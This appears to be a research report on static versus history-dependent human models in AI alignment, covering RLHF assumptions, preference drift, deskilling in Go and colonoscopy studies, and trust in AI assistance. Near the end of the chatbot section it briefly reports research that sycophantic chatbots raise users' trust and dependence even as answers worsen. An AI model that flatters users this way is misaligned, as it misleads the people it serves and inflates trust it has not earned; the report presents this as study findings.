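# Static and history-dependent models of human choice in AI alignment

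## What a static model of human choice assumes

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Few people can write down what they want in a form a machine could use, so most alignment methods start from choices. A person picks one answer over another, demonstrates a task or skips a song, and an algorithm infers the preference behind the choice. This inference requires a model of how people choose, usually a static human model, in which a choice depends only on the present situation and fixed preferences. In a history-dependent human model, the choice can also depend on past observations, choices and interactions.

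The difference probably matters little for someone who rates forty pairs of answers in an afternoon. It matters more for someone who has used the same assistant for a year and in that time has learned the job, found where the assistant fails, and possibly changed what they want from it.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for a person or a machine. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes that represents what a person wants. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes this as an agent exploring an environment and learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise reward. Researchers who want to learn a person's preferences work in the opposite direction, observing what the person does and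 looking for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

People do not always take the best option, so the model has to leave room for error. The standard device is Boltzmann choice, the assumption that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is large. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this formula can describe many kinds of human behaviour. Someone who compares two video clips chooses from a set of two. Someone who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses from every way of doing it, and someone who switches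 a robot off chooses that over letting it carry on. Each choice is then evidence about the reward function, and Bayes' rule gives the updated belief.

With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

The log-odds of choosing A, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal β · (r(A) − r(B)). With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 means the person picks A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 1.39 means about 80%.

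In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this form to training deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Because human raters make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, they also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never rises above 95%.

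### Two models of the same person

Written out, the static human model is

P(choice | situation, fixed preferences)

and the history-dependent one is

P(choice | situation, internal state)

where the internal state is whatever a person carries from the past into the next choice: beliefs, skills, expectations, habits, preferences. The second form needs a companion, the update rule, which specifies how the internal state changes after each experience:

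next internal state = U(internal state, situation, choice, what happened)

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who uses an AI coding assistant. At first she accepts its suggestions so she can work quickly. When some turn out to be wrong, she starts asking for explanations and checking the code. After a run of good suggestions, she relaxes again. She may therefore accept a suggestion one month and scrutinize the same suggestion the next, but a static model assigns the same probability of acceptance in both months. In Chen and colleagues' formal model, each action depends on the preceding interaction and on a hidden state that covers the person's goals, beliefs, expertise and mental picture of the collaborator.

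A static model can represent the effects of history if "the situation" includes the person's entire history. But then no situation would occur twice, and a model with a separate entry for every possible history could learn nothing from data. The update rule in a history-dependent model is an assumption about which parts of the history matter. When designers do include history, it tends to be the machine's rather than the person's. Christiano and colleagues, for example, remark that a reward function could depend on the whole sequence of observations in a clip, but this would still leave out everything the judge had seen before the clip began.

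### Where the static form enters

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its key assumption was originally that the behaviour is optimal, according to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Later researchers relaxed this assumption by allowing for people who are uncertain or by estimating people's characteristic mistakes from data. But according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), all of that work still takes the human policy to be fixed over time. For example, these models allow for a person who plays chess badly, but they assume that the person's skill doesn't change.

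In reward modelling, developers train a network to predict human judgements and then use its scores as the reward for training an AI system. This is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described as the central method for fine-tuning large language models. The paper represents the usual data-collection step in RLHF as y = f(H, x, ε), where a human H looks at an example x and produces feedback y with some random noise ε. H has no time index, so the thousandth judgement comes from the same H as the first, and if the two disagree about the same example, only ε can account for it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, has no separate reward model, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues,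 2024) still counts it among the methods that represent human preferences by a reward or utility function.

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define that function by a set of "static reward parameters", which the human observes before the first move. Both players' policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the human may give up some reward to teach the robot, for instance by explaining how to make coffee instead of just making it. But neither the human's reward function nor the human's knowledge of it can change during the game.

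Then there is personalisation. Tan and colleagues note that many papers on recommender systems treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that those are the most rewarding. Such a system can refresh its estimates every night and still have a static model of the person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate assistants that do the refreshing by a moving average:

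new estimate = (1 − λ) · old estimate + λ · the user's current values

The estimate follows the user closely when λ is high and lags behind when λ is low, but in both cases it only reacts to changes that have already happened. The simulated users have their own update rule, with separate terms for random exploration, social influence, the assistant's pull and feedback from the environment. The assistant's formula contains none of these terms, so it can't explain why a user changed or predict how they will change next.

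### What the assumption buys

The main benefit of a static human model is more usable data, because every answer a person has ever given bears on the same unknown quantity and can be pooled with the rest. Christiano and colleagues keep a single database of comparisons and minimise one error summed over it, and reordering the comparisons doesn't change the sum. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fit is ordinary logistic regression, which any statistics package can do in seconds. A history-dependent model also needs the order and timing of the answers, and it has to estimate an initial state and an update rule from the same number of answers.

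In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) say that researchers use simple human models mainly because they are tractable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the assumption of stable preferences in *Constructive Alignment*, but grant that it makes formal modelling possible.

A static model may also be accurate enough when the interaction is short. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A person's idea of what a backflip looks like is unlikely to change much within an hour, and only a large change would spoil the result. This argument rests on plausibility, because a successful backflip doesn't show how stable the judgements were. But it suggests that a static model needs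 more justification for a year of daily use than for an afternoon of labelling.

### The jazz listener

Pooling choices can hide how they change over time. Suppose a music service offers a listener ten choices between a jazz track and a pop track in the first week, and ten more in the fourth. The listener picks jazz twice in the first week and eight times in the fourth.

| Data | Jazz picks | Share | Log-odds for jazz |
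|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 of 10 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Week 4 | 8 of 10 | 80% | +1.39 |
| Both weeks pooled | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |

With β set to 1, the log-odds are the Bradley–Terry estimate of how much more reward the listener gets from jazz than from pop. A static fit to all twenty choices puts that difference at zero, which implies that the listener is indifferent. But the listener clearly favoured pop in the first week and jazz in the fourth.

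The estimate is zero partly because the listener made the same number of choices in each week. Had the listener used the service more in the fourth week and picked jazz 32 times out of 40, the pooled share would be 34 out of 50, or 68%. The estimated taste would then depend on how much the listener used the service each week, which has nothing to do with taste.

A history-dependent model can match both weeks, and the actual sequence of picks is about 47 times more probable under separate weekly rates than under a constant 50%. Part of that advantage comes from having a second number to adjust. Forecasting the fifth week is harder because the forecast depends on the update rule. If the rule adds a constant 0.92 to the log-odds each week, the forecast is 91% jazz. If the rule levels off, the forecast stays near 80%. The modeller cannot choose between these rules from two weeks of data alone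 and needs something more, such as a theory of how tastes develop or data from other listeners.

### Why the same person chooses differently later

The twenty choices also don't show why the listener changed. There are at least four possible reasons, and the service should respond differently depending on which one applies.

The listener may have learned something. Perhaps they had heard little jazz and didn't know in week 1 that they would enjoy it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar example, a film viewer who tries a range of genres before finding out that they like thrillers most. In one of their models, the person makes Boltzmann choices based on a current estimate of the reward, and that estimate approaches a fixed true reward function. Learning about the world has the same structure, as when a commuter finds out that one road is always blocked at eight. If the listener was learning,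 their later choices are better evidence of what they like, even of what they would have enjoyed in week 1.

Alternatively, the listener's expectations of the AI may have changed. If the service's early jazz recommendations were bad and its later ones good, the listener could have liked jazz equally throughout, and their choices in week 1 would reflect their opinion of the recommender. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found experimentally that whether human trainers give positive or negative feedback on a decision depends on the agent's current policy. Much earlier work had assumed that it depends only on the behaviour the trainer wants to teach. Feedback that depends on the agent's policy goes out of date when the developer replaces the system, even if the person has not changed.

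The third possibility is preference change, a change in what the person wants. The listener really did prefer pop and really does prefer jazz now, so the service has to decide which preference to serve. Choices alone cannot distinguish this from learning, because a fixed reward with a changing estimate of it can produce the same sequence of log-odds as a changing reward. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what the listener had heard before, what they say about the change, or how they react to information that should affect a learner's choices but not a changed taste.

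Finally, the change could be noise. A listener who chose at random would show a gap of six or more picks between the two weeks about once in 85 tries. That is unlikely for any one listener, but not surprising on a service with millions of users. The amount of noise can also change. Lindner and El-Assady mention that a user's energy and motivation may vary during an interaction, and a natural way to model a tired rater is with a lower β. A lower β moves the log-odds towards zero but cannot turn −1.39 into +1.39, so it could explain a listener who drifts towards 50%, but not one who crosses it.

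In this report, feedback drift means any change over time in people's judgements of the same kind of item, whatever the cause. Pooling those judgements is the right response only when the cause is noise.

### From a passing remark to a research programme

In 2022, Lindner and El-Assady called the static assumption a major limitation of most human models in reinforcement learning, because both the user and the system accumulate knowledge that changes how they interact. Casper and colleagues treated the issue more briefly in their long 2023 survey of RLHF. They wrote that human preferences evolve over time and are hard to model accurately, and classed this as a "fundamental" problem, meaning one that would take a different method to solve. They were more critical of current techniques for treating disagreement as noise. In three studies they cited, evaluators agreed with one another or with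 the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. This criticism concerns differences between people, but the same ε also absorbs differences between a person's earlier and later judgements.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work, observes that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change with experience. Tan and colleagues made a related normative argument in 2024, that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what being aligned with that person means.

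The 2026 papers go further and propose replacement models, but they disagree about what changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the true reward function fixed and let the person's estimate of it improve. They name as their closest predecessor the assistive bandit, a 2019 model by Chan and colleagues in which a robot helps someone who is still learning which option gives the highest reward. Kanwal and Tran treat the preferences themselves as variables that change through interaction. Their approach belongs to the same family as dynamic reward models, in which the reward function can change over time. Chen and colleagues let the reward depend on the history of the collaboration, and add that an answer the user likes now may lead to overreliance later.

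These proposals rest on different kinds of evidence. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of psychology and economics to show that preferences change, which seems hard to dispute. Chen and colleagues report the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 70 participants, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theorems about idealised learners, and Tomašev and colleagues combine analysis with simulated populations. Together, these are strong evidence that the static assumption is false, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it does in a given product. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledged at the outset that more realistic human models will probably make reinforcement learning harder, since a system that can no longer rely on unbiased feedback has less information from which to learn a good policy.

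## How people's knowledge, skill and trust change as they use AI

To find out whether an AI system has changed a person, researchers need to see what the person does without its help, because someone who follows a good suggestion does better on that task even if they learn nothing from it. Researchers can measure unaided performance while the person still uses the AI at other times, or after the person has lost access to it. The results can differ because a habit may last only while the person has access to the AI.

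### Learning from a stronger player

Go is a convenient game for studying this, because the programs are far stronger than any human and tournament players still have to choose their own moves. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Serious players now routinely use such programs as tutors and to review their games.

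Choi and colleagues analysed nearly 750,000 moves by professional Go players, according to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. The quality of the moves had changed little until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. According to *Computers and chess masters*, quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and settled about two percentage points above its old level in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

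This evidence is observational, and other things about professional Go may have changed after 2017. But players in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. That makes the program a more likely cause of the improvement, although army players may also have had less time to practise.

It is less clear what the players learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, which could be plain copying. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that play also became more novel and that this was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players were exploring for themselves, although a move that is new to human play can still come straight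 from a program.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested the transfer of knowledge more directly, with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The researchers searched the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that distinguish its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles built on three or four of these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same patterns without help.

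Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, with a solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. All four improved, though one only went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Because all four received the lesson, the study cannot show whether they learned the patterns or learned to look for strange moves in general, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. They call the result a proof of concept. The grandmasters played without AI help, but they were tested only once after the lesson, so the study cannot show how long the knowledge lasted.

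### Detecting polyps during and after AI assistance

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and researchers have asked how this affects doctors' own ability to find adenomas.

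Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The doctors were all experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News.

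Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 examinations, they measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. AI raised this rate only among the inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 39.5%, and neither they nor the experienced doctors showed a significant lasting effect. The researchers had expected AI to raise detection in both groups and the gain to last.

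| Doctors and timing | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced, AI still in use for other patients | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Nearly all of the apparent gain in the last row comes from differences in which doctors did the examinations, which the odds ratio adjusts for. Three inexperienced doctors with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the other doctors counted for more in the combined share. If every doctor had kept the rate they had at the start, that share would still have risen to about 36%. The jazz listener's pooled log-odds shifted for a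 similar reason when the number of choices differed between weeks.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary, with recovery some time after AI use stops. They cite a separate study which found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on. If that habit carries over to examinations without AI, detection would fall for as long as doctors keep alternating between examinations with and without it. If the loss is temporary, a history-dependent model would need an update rule that lets performance recover after AI use stops. Romańczyk, who led the Polish study with Budzyń, also suspected over-reliance on AI, but Fortune (2025) reported this as speculation.

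A less interesting explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI. They detected no more with it than without it, so they had little reason to change how they searched.

Both studies compare different periods, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. In Poland, seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of detecting an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 or over as in younger patients, compared with 0.69 times as high after exposure to AI. The Polish analysis adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for unrecorded differences. In Norway, about 17 months separated the average examinations in the first and third phases, and the inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss of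 skill. Pedersen and colleagues point to the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

### When biased output shifts a person's own judgement

Psychologists can use harmless tasks to study how biased AI affects people, whereas hospitals can't deliberately give doctors a biased system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The right answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but the first fifty participants gave it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave it 65% of the time.

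The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then called every set of faces "more sad". If the faces contain no information about the label, always answering "more sad" is right 53% of the time, and no other strategy does better. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. In principle, a reward model trained on noisy human judgements could likewise exaggerate a small bias that its raters share.

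New participants then worked with the biased network. They did 150 trials alone, followed by 300 in which they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers are the important ones, because they gave them before seeing what the network made of those faces. Alone, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network they averaged 56.3%, and the share kept rising. Further groups saw human answers instead, or received a false label for the source:

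| Source of the other answer | What participants believed | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant change (average 51.5%) |

Both the content of the answers and the AI label therefore contributed. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with another person.

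A static model would treat this movement as part of the noise term, ε. Averaging more answers removes noise only when the errors go in different directions, and here they increasingly went in the same direction, so collecting more judgements would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Some movement also happened without any AI. The first fifty participants said "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% after that. Without the trials that participants did alone, some of this practice effect would have been mixed up with the effect of the AI.

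The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Glickman and Sharot found that the two effects were equally large on a common scale, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an AI has influenced them.

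The faces and dots experiments do not show how long the shift lasts, since the AI was present until the end. In a further experiment with 100 people, the AI's effect outlasted exposure to its output, though possibly not by much. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing images from Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose white men 32% of the time beforehand and significantly more often afterwards, when the generated images were no longer on the screen. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not change.

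### Learning where the AI fails

The developer in Chen and colleagues' example, who checks her assistant's code more carefully after bad suggestions, has not necessarily become a better or worse programmer. She has changed her mental model of the assistant, meaning her idea of when it is right. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe such a model formally. For each case the person either uses the AI's answer or gives their own:

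final answer = the AI's answer if r = 1, the person's own answer if r = 0

The rule r is the mental model, and experience changes it. At the start, the person has only a general policy, such as using the AI whenever they are unsure. As they see the AI get cases right or wrong, they remember each case along with a lesson about whether to rely on the AI there. They compare each new case with the ones they remember. If any are similar enough, the person decides whether to rely on the AI by a weighted vote of those lessons, with closer matches counting for more. If none are, the person uses the general policy.

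Mozannar and colleagues assume that the person's skill at the task stays fixed, which makes the model easier to work with but leaves out the changes that the Go and colonoscopy researchers looked for. They tested their approach with crowd workers, who first reviewed selected examples of an AI's successes and failures, then answered questions about text passages with its help. About half of the workers correctly identified where the AI tended to err, and those workers performed better. This fits the idea that an accurate mental model helps, but workers who drew the right lesson may also have been more capable or attentive to begin with.

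A mental model also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate on average but make the person and the AI less accurate together. Suppose an accountant classifies 500 domestic and 500 foreign invoices a month, and gets 80% of each kind right on her own. The old AI is right on 95% of domestic invoices and 65% of foreign ones. After a few months of trial and error, she uses its answers for domestic invoices and does the foreign ones herself. Then an update raises the AI's accuracy on foreign invoices to 98%, but lowers it on domestic ones to 70%.

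| Situation | Domestic right | Foreign right | Accuracy of the two together | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, accountant knows its weak spot | 475 | 400 | 87.5% | 80% |
| New AI, accountant keeps her old habits | 350 | 400 | 75% | 84% |
| New AI, accountant has relearned | 400 | 490 | 89% | 84% |

The update makes the AI four points better but makes the accountant and the AI together more than twelve points worse. The accountant would do better to switch the AI off until she has learned its new weak spot, after which the update helps.

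How long this takes depends on which of the AI's answers she checks. If she checks ten domestic invoices, she should expect to find about three mistakes. The old version would have made at most one mistake in about 90% of such batches, so a small sample is probably enough to warn her. But the habits that made her efficient also keep her from seeing the new errors. She has stopped checking domestic invoices because the AI used to be good at them, and she has no reason to look at its answers on foreign ones.

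Telling the accountant that the new version is more accurate is unlikely to help much. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found in 2019 that a stated accuracy affects people's trust, but Mozannar and colleagues note that the effect fades quickly once people have seen the system at work. The accountant also can't work out from an average which invoices to check. A developer could test for the problem before release by running the new version on the cases the old one got right and counting how many it also gets right. In this example, it gets at most 675 of those 800 cases right.

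The accountant's old habits can also mislead the developer. Like the trainers that MacGlashan and colleagues studied, she judges answers partly by her opinion of the system, which she formed while using an earlier version. If the developer treats her acceptance of an answer as approval of the new version, the training data will contain her mistake.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, which could in principle save users from having to find every weak spot themselves. But users still have to learn how much to trust a stated probability of 70%. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how hard this is to learn.

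A doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient. She has her own confidence, h, that the patient would benefit, and then sees the AI's confidence, b. She decides, later finds out whether treatment was the right choice, and moves on to the next patient. The best rule is to treat when the chance of benefit, given both h and b, is high enough. If treating a patient who would benefit is worth four units more than not treating them, and not treating a patient who wouldn't benefit is worth one unit more than treating them, she should treat whenever that chance is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

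She doesn't know the chance for each combination of h and b, so she has to learn it. One of the paper's datasets has four levels of human confidence and thirteen of AI confidence, which gives 52 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward lost compared with having used the best rule throughout. They prove that, whatever method she uses to learn, there are situations in which her expected regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to

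√(|H| · |B| · T)

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of levels of human and AI confidence.

The task becomes easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, which means that a positive outcome never becomes less likely when either of them goes up. The doctor then needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of her own, so she has four numbers to learn instead of 52 separate decisions. For this case the paper gives a learning method whose expected regret grows no faster than

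√(|H| · T · log T)

The number of AI confidence levels no longer appears in the formula, so it doesn't matter how finely the AI divides its scale. The formulas omit constant factors, which limits their use for small cases. With thirteen levels, alignment removes a factor of √13, about 3.6, but the logarithm adds a factor of about 2.6 after a thousand decisions. With a hundred levels, alignment would remove a factor of ten. In either case, the average loss per decision is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions.

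Developers usually aim for calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But in earlier work, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed that even with a calibrated AI, a rational person who puts more trust in its more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions, because the AI's confidence can fit badly with what the person already knows.

To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on records from two studies. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game, and in the other, 471 people made 15,063 predictions on four tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. Algorithms that assumed alignment had less regret than one that did not, even where alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task in which people guessed incomes from census data, where the chance of a positive outcome did not rise steadily with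 the AI's confidence.

The researchers did not watch people learn. They shuffled the records into random order a hundred times, which would have erased any learning by the original participants. The results therefore concern how much there is to learn, and people may be much slower than the algorithms. The theory assumes that the decision maker always finds out the right answer, but a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. The theory also assumes that the AI doesn't change, so after an update like the accountant's, the learner would have to start again on at least some of the combinations.

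### Everyday use of chatbots

People use chatbots for so many tasks that there is no single detection rate to follow over time. The amount of use, such as the number of sessions, is easier to measure, but it can stay the same even when people start treating the AI's answers differently. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) gives the example of someone who gets a seriously wrong answer. They may go on using the AI just as often, but instead of accepting its answers as they used to, they now look up the sources and compare them before deciding.

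Ru's paper is conceptual and reports no new data, but it discusses two recent surveys. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This is an association, so confidence may reduce effort, or people who find a task unimportant may both trust the AI and think less about it. Workers also said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it and from doing tasks to overseeing them. Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people three times, which at least shows the order of their answers, and distinguished handing over a piece of work from handing over the direction of one's thinking. But they too relied on self-reports, and they explicitly do not claim to have measured changes in ability. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments misjudged an influence that had occurred minutes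 earlier, so self-reports covering weeks or months of chatbot use deserve some caution.

Trust in an AI can also grow for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They found that sycophantic answers can increase users' trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it, while making them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with another person. In Mozannar and colleagues' model, people revise their reliance on an AI only when they see it succeed or fail. A user who trusts a chatbot more because it agreed with them is updating by a different rule, and their trust could keep rising while the answers get worse.

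## Models of how experience changes preferences

An update rule can describe how people's wants change with experience, just as it can describe changes in skill or trust. Economists wrote such rules decades before recommender systems existed, mostly to explain why people who consume something often go on to consume more of it. Computer scientists have since written update rules for people who receive recommendations. The models differ on basic points, including whether hearing a song four times in a row makes a listener want it more or less.

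### Habits and addiction

In the simplest models of habit formation, the state variable is a habit level, an average of past consumption in which recent consumption counts for more:

next habit = (1 − d) · habit + d · consumption

Enjoyment then depends on consumption minus some fraction of the habit. If the fraction is one half, someone used to four cups of coffee a day needs five cups to enjoy coffee as much as a newcomer enjoys three, because 5 − 2 = 3. The model predicts that people who have consumed a lot will keep consuming a lot while enjoying it less, and in basic versions they don't anticipate this.

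The consumers in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) do see it coming. Their enjoyment at any moment depends on how much they consume now, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S, which grows with use and fades at a rate δ:

rate of change of S = c − δ · S

They choose a plan for their whole lives that takes the future effects of S into account. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. In their model this happens when

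(σ + 2δ) · a > b

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a measures how much a larger stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more, and b measures how quickly further additions to the stock become more harmful. People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

If the effect is strong enough, small differences between people grow. Suppose the stock fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that consuming 5 units a year maintains a stock of 10, and that any departure from 10 grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. Someone who starts with a stock of 11 consumes 5.6 units a year at first, and someone who starts at 9 consumes 4.4. Twenty years later, the first consumes 9.4 units a year and the second 0.6. Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain why many people smoke heavily or not at all, and few smoke lightly. Their theory also implies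 that people end strong addictions abruptly, and that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* tests the model on adults from a national health survey. The estimates suggest that smoking is addictive and that smokers are not short-sighted about it. This is evidence against the basic habit model, but it does not show whether smokers' tastes change, because people whose tastes are changing can also look ahead.

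### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

Becker and Murphy describe their consumers as having stable preferences, meaning that one fixed function gives the enjoyment from every combination of present consumption and stock, S. The model is still history-dependent, because what a person buys depends on S.

Becker had taken this position earlier, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which proposes that economists treat tastes as stable and look for other causes when behaviour changes. One of its examples is the old observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. According to Stigler and Becker, what people want is music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and "consumption capital", the knowledge and skill they have built up:

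appreciation = M(hours, capital)

capital = h(past appreciation, education)

As capital grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation. The same amount of appreciation then takes less time, so people consume more of it, although their taste for it hasn't changed. With heroin, past euphoria lowers the capital, so each dose produces less euphoria. The user may then take more heroin, even though they end up with less euphoria.

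Choices alone cannot distinguish this account from one with changing tastes, just as they could not in the case of the jazz listener's switch from pop. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of an hour of jazz is taste × skill. In one version, taste stays at 1 and skill rises from 0.5 to 2 over a year. In the other, skill stays at 1 and taste makes the same rise. Enjoyment is the same every day in both versions, so they predict the same choices. Stigler and Becker come close to saying this when they restate their result as a rise in the marginal utility of time spent on music, "even though tastes were unchanged". They also concede that their thesis has no direct proof. An opinion piece in Mises Daily objects that they have eliminated changes in taste only by renaming them.

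That objection is fair for a log of song choices, but the capital account also makes predictions about other data. It implies that education, which adds to music capital, should increase listening to the kind of music it prepares people for. It also implies that demand for harmfully addictive goods responds little to price, so a tax on heroin would mostly take money from addicts without much reducing their use. Neither prediction follows from merely saying that tastes have changed. How far an AI system can separate learning from changed tastes in its own data is a question for methods of goal inference.

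The choice of model also affects judgements about welfare. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. This follows only if one fixed utility function ranks the lives with and without heroin. If heroin changes what the person wants, they may rank the two lives differently before and after using it.

### Satiation

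Models for recommender systems have to predict what one person will do over the next few recommendations, and over that time boredom matters. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) builds on a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit, in which a decision maker repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Usually each option's average reward is fixed. Here each option k also has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and, apart from random noise, changes by

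next s = γ · (s + 1) if k was just chosen

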